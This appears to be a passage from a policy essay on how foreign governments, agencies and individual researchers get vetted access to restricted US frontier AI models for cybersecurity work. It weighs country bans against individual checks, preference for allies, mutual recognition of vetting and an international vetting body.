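A week later the Commission published a plan for AI and cybersecurity. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the plan as mostly recommendations that relied on negotiated access to American models. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by September, about five months after Anthropic announced the first version. The agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).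 The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a blueprint for structured access to advanced models, with a secure platform for testing them due by the end of 2026. The platform could settle in advance the security questions that delayed ENISA's access, but an American order could still prevent it from getting any models to test.

Other European plans aim at independence. French leaders urged their government to speed up its support for Mistral, a French AI developer. The Commission proposed a law to expand the EU's computing infrastructure, and a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK said they would design a "fully sovereign" British model. RUSI doubts that any of this will make Europe fully independent. A European model would protect European users from a US decision to cut them off if it were good enough to replace Mythos. But Faith Chebet, the independent Kenyan researcher,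 would still depend on foreign governments, since France or Britain could cut her off too.

Companies can also promise to resist orders to cut off foreign customers. After an earlier trade dispute, Microsoft told European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to stop its cloud services in Europe. Anthropic cooperated instead and got the controls lifted in less than three weeks, which was probably faster than a lawsuit. A lawsuit would have been more useful to foreign customers in the long run if a judge had ruled on whether the department had the authority to impose the controls.

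Many countries are turning to open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. It also lists regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. Both RUSI and the Stimson Center expect American restrictions to push more countries towards Chinese models.

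That is plausible, but the evidence so far shows only that the alternatives exist. Latam-GPT launched in February, months before the order, and countries also want open models because of cost and local languages. In cybersecurity, relying on open models also means being some months behind the best closed ones.

### The case for preferring allies

Governments that trust each other can share what they know about an applicant. If a British testing firm applies for Mythos, British agencies are more likely than American ones to know who really owns it, and the two already exchange intelligence. American agencies could not expect the same help in checking a firm in a hostile country.

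Agreements between allies are also easier to enforce. An American prosecutor can use a treaty to seek the extradition of a hacker from London, but has little chance of extraditing one from Moscow. An allied government can promise to inspect the organisations it recommends, and it would risk losing its own access if it broke that promise.

Allies may be less likely to pass the technology on. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for a diplomatic strategy to keep allies from supplying adversaries with technology the United States wants to control, MeriTalk reports. Officials who want allies to promise this have a reason to offer them access in return.

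These arguments support treating allied governments better than the June order did, but they are less conclusive about individual companies and people. The partner whose links to China reportedly worried US officials was in South Korea, an American ally, and many engineers at American companies are foreign nationals.

Being an ally is also a matter of degree. The United States named Kenya a major non-NATO ally in 2024, but Kenya doesn't have Britain's close intelligence relationship with Washington. A rule that favoured "allies" might admit or exclude Chebet, depending on who wrote the list of allies.

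### The case against excluding countries

People in different countries use much of the same software. If Chebet finds a flaw in a program that hospitals in Nairobi and Ohio both run, her report protects both. An attacker who breaks into a poorly defended supplier abroad may also be able to reach the supplier's American customers.

American vendors can reduce this problem by fixing their own products, since a Kenyan bank gets Microsoft's patches without access to Mythos. But a local company may have built the bank's payment system, and American vendors won't scan that for flaws. Someone local has to find them, and attackers can look for them with open models.

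Excluding a whole country also denies access to many honest people. Suppose 100,000 people apply from a country where 1 in 1,000 applicants is dangerous, ten times the rate in the earlier worked example. The table compares a ban on all of them with the check from that example, which stops 90% of dangerous applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of honest ones.

| Rule | Dangerous people stopped | Dangerous people admitted | Honest people refused |
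|---|---|---|---|
| Individual check | 90 | 10 | 1,998 |
| Ban on the whole country | 100 | 0 | 99,900 |

Compared with the check, the ban stops ten additional dangerous people and refuses almost 98,000 additional honest ones. The ban could still be the better rule if the check was bad at catching trained spies with convincing false identities, or if one of those ten people could cause a disaster. Those possibilities are a reason to exclude a few hostile states from the most dangerous tiers, but a weak reason to exclude most of the world, particularly from tools that only confirm known flaws.

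Excluding other countries also deprives the United States of information. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that keeping out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared emergency, such as a financial crash caused by AI. AISI's published tests support this argument, because they gave everyone, including Americans, an independent view of what Mythos could do.

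Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told The Parliament Magazine that selective distribution creates a bottleneck for access to this power and affects Europe's technological sovereignty. A government that controls access can use it in negotiations unrelated to security. There is no public evidence that the US government has traded access to Mythos for concessions elsewhere. But the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains and critical minerals, while the June order was still in force.

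### What US policy says about sharing with other governments

American policy has favoured exporting AI while keeping the power to stop it. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote packages of American technology to allies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) lists AI models and cybersecurity measures among the packages' contents and requires the packages to comply with export controls. The June order therefore surprised customers, but it didn't strictly contradict the earlier policy.

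The framework under Executive Order 14409 is unpublished, so outsiders don't know how it treats other countries. In August, Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. The matter was still unsettled when Conner wrote in October.

ENISA's access shows that foreign governments can get at least some restricted models after release. It doesn't show what access they have before release, when the trusted-partner list matters most. Techzine reported that neither ENISA nor AISI had Mythos 5.1 in September. An American rule against early sharing could explain this, but so could a choice by Anthropic or slow negotiations.

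Trump's AI framework does little about foreign developers. It is voluntary and excludes open models, and one source told Axios that China "doesn't care" about staying on good terms with Washington, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Any restrictions on using Chinese models would have to come from separate talks about access and government purchasing.

### Recognising each other's vetting

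Under mutual recognition, each country would check its own applicants against an agreed standard, and developers elsewhere would accept the result. Kenya's cybersecurity authorities could confirm Chebet's identity and contact the companies that received her reports, since they can check Kenyan records much more easily than Anthropic can. An American developer would then only need to decide which tier of access her credential unlocked.

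Nobody appears to have tried this for restricted AI models. The closest example is Anthropic's acceptance of CHECK, through which an American company relies partly on British security clearances. But the arrangement is one-way, and Anthropic can still refuse a CHECK company.

Mutual recognition needs common standards, and several proposals would supply them. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help shape controls so that countries apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". RUSI wants countries to design their access rules to work together from the start. It suggests agreeing quickly on a shared vocabulary, minimum disclosure and published criteria for trusted status, and leaving formal standards until later. *Allies and partners*, an Atlantic Council paper (Scott and Pan, 2026), calls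 for cross-border coalitions, interoperable standards and shared public institutions.

The main danger is that a criminal would only need to get past the scheme's most careless country. A government might also certify its own hackers as honest researchers. Member countries could audit one another, start with low-risk tiers such as Anthropic's Defense Access, and suspend any country that repeatedly approved dangerous people.

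Recognition would also have to bind the US government to some extent. A Kenyan credential would have been useless on 12 June, however carefully officials had checked Chebet, because the order covered all foreigners. A useful agreement would therefore require a member to give notice, reasons and a time limit before cutting off another member's approved users, except in real emergencies.

### An international vetting body

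An international body could vet people from countries that lack the staff to do it themselves, and would apply the same standard to a Kenyan as to an American. It would need developers to accept its findings and governments to share some intelligence with it. Governments rarely share secrets widely, so its checks on suspected spies might be weaker than checks run by a few close allies.

The largest obstacle is American opposition. *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), published by the White House, reports that its science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke at the February 2026 summit of rejecting global governance in favour of national "AI sovereignty". Chatham House considers global rules on advanced AI unachievable without the United States and its companies. It hoped the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance,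 held in July, would lead to more cooperation among middle powers. It suggested global governance measures such as sharing information and setting up emergency channels, but did not include vetting users.

A smaller club is more realistic. Chatham House reports that in June G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced models, though no public agreement followed. Such a club could draw on existing intelligence ties, but Chatham House warns that it would increase fears of a widening gap between countries with and without access. Kenya is not in the G7, so Chebet would gain nothing unless the club accepted applicants from non-member countries.

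A new body would also have to work faster than governments have so far. ENISA waited more than three months after Anthropic's offer for testing to start, even though both sides wanted an agreement, and open models may catch up with a restricted one in not much longer than that. Starting with an existing organisation, such as the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, would save time. The Forum admits teams from many countries, and Anthropic already recognises its full members. It could help a national response team outside the G7 to qualify, but it would not help a researcher who works alone.
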